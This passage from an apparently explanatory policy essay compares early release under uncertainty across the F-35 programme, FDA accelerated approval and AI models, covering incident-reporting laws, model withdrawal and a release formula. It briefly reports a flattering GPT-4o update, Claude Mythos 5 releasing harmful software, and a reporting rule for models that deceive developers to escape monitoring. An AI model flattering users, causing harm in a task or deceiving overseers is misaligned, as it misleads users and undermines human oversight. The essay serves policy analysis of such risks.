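The Pentagon began buying F-35s before the production decision. According to Flying's *Snowballing Delays In F-35 Development Lead To Increased DOD Risk, GAO Says*, it planned to buy up to 152 a year in "low-rate" production, close to the full rate, and would own about a third of its planned fleet by the time it made that decision.

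A fault found late has to be fixed in every aircraft already built as well as on the production line. In 2013 the GAO put the expected cost of such rework at about $1.7 billion. The programme's total acquisition cost has risen to $46.6 billion above its 2012 baseline, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, but much of that increase has other causes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the programme's head later blamed delays to an upgrade on trying to develop, test and operate the jet at the same time.

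Waiting would have had drawbacks too. The factory would have had less work, and pilots would have flown older aircraft for longer. The National Research Council's *A New Paradigm for Testing and Evaluation in Defense Acquisition* (1998) points out that a military may need a new weapon in an emergency before it is fully ready, and that even a partly successful one may deter an enemy. These are good reasons to build some aircraft early, but they don't show that the Pentagon needed to build hundreds early.

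The council also observes that the military almost never cancels a weapon because of a test, and thinks it shouldn't. Complex weapons cost too much to test in the numbers needed for a clear pass or fail. By the final test, many people also have reasons to continue. Programme managers win promotion by moving a weapon to the next stage, and members of Congress want to protect jobs in their districts. *F-35 testing report reveals problems with production decisions*, from POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, adds that the law gives Congress no explicit way to object to full-rate production, apart from its control of the budget.

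### Incident reports for AI

AI companies usually have no obligation to do a confirming study after they release a model. California and New York have instead passed laws that require them to report serious incidents.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million |
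| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California requires developers to report only a few kinds of incident. They must report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Even if nobody is hurt, they must report a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's definitions are similar.

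Most of the AI failures described so far would probably not qualify. The flattering GPT-4o update would not. Neither would Claude Mythos 5's release of harmful software, because nobody was injured and Anthropic found no attempt to deceive it. California therefore requires less detail about near misses from AI developers than from self-driving car companies, which must report hard braking. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations could also exclude dangerous models if developers learn to train them with less computing power.

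California's deadline starts when an incident is discovered, so it doesn't speed up detection. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January incident. Regulators also have to check that reports are complete. Makers of medical devices have long had to report injuries to the FDA, but *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes research that found at least 12,000 injuries missing from the count. The researchers said the agency had allowed some companies to send incomplete, inaccurate and late information.

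Even a prompt and accurate report does not stop anything by itself. In California, the report goes to the state's emergency services office, which has no power under SB 53 to withdraw a model.

### What a developer can take back

A developer can withdraw a model hosted on its own servers within hours or days, but it cannot recall published weights. If people find a dangerous use for a model a year after its weights are published, the old copies will still work even if the developer publishes a warning or a safer version.

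Even a hosted model becomes harder to withdraw once people depend on it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. So many users protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Businesses that have built a model into their software may need weeks to test a substitute. Hospitals had the same problem with their sepsis alerts.

A developer can reduce this problem by keeping the previous version running and telling customers from the start that it may withdraw the new one. It should also practise the rollback, since an untested plan may fail when needed.

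### When early release is defensible

A simple calculation shows when releasing first is better than waiting. Let p be the chance that the product is good, b the benefit of a year's use if it is, and h the harm of a year's use if it isn't. Waiting for the evidence would delay a good product by W years. If the product is bad, early release exposes people to it for E years until the evidence arrives, and for another L years until someone withdraws it. Early release does more good than harm on average if

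p × b × W > (1 − p) × h × (E + L)

Suppose a drug has a 60 percent chance of being good, waiting would take three years, and b and h are equal. For every 1,000 patients taking the drug, early release has an expected gain of 1,800 patient-years of benefit. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues found that the median time from accelerated approval to a final decision, including withdrawn drugs, was 3.0 years if the confirming trial was already under way and 6.0 years if it wasn't. The expected loss is 1,200 patient-years with the trial under way and 2,400 without, so this drug is worth releasing early only if its trial has already begun.

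Early release needs a deadline because, in the formula, E can otherwise grow until the harm from bad products outweighs the benefit from good ones. Missing the deadline also has to have consequences. US accelerated approval continues by default when a trial is late, so the FDA has to act to end it. The European Union's conditional approvals for medicines last one year, so the company has to apply for renewal. The European default seems better, although a regulator can still renew too readily.

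The developer also has to decide in advance what to measure, or the evidence may not settle the question. The FDA often accepted a second surrogate measure as confirmation of the first, which left doctors unsure whether a drug prolonged life. In weapons tests, a panel that includes the programme manager's representatives decides afterwards which failures count. OpenAI measured whether users liked the GPT-4o update, but it needed to know whether the model's advice was good.

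To keep L short, somebody must have the power to stop the release and be willing to use it. The FDA has that power, but the Makena case took two and a half years. The Pentagon's testing office can only report what it finds. California's motor vehicle department did better when it barred Waymo from freeways after a few near misses. OpenAI quickly stopped its own release of GPT-4o, but a company may hesitate if the faulty product is profitable.

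The number of users does not appear in the formula because it multiplies both sides equally. Limiting exposure still makes sense because p is only an estimate, often made by a developer who wants to launch. A small release limits the damage if the estimate is too optimistic, and makes withdrawal easier. The F-35 and the GPT-4o update both had too much exposure by this standard. The case for wide early access is stronger for cancer drugs, because patients can choose to take the risk and may die before the evidence arrives. Koopman and Wagner's Positive Trust Balance also accepts some uncertainty when self-driving cars launch, but pedestrians have not agreed to the risk.

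Published weights fail the last requirement because the developer can't really withdraw them once people have copies. L then lasts as long as people use those copies, so early release is defensible only if p is very high or h is very small. Many small models meet that standard because they add little to what people can already do. Publication also has benefits that a hosted service lacks, such as letting outside researchers examine the model directly.

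For a more capable model, a developer could offer a hosted version first and publish the weights once it has enough evidence. The developer would learn from the hosted version how people normally use the model, but not what they would do after removing its safeguards. It would have to remove the safeguards itself in a secure sandbox and stress-test the model without them.
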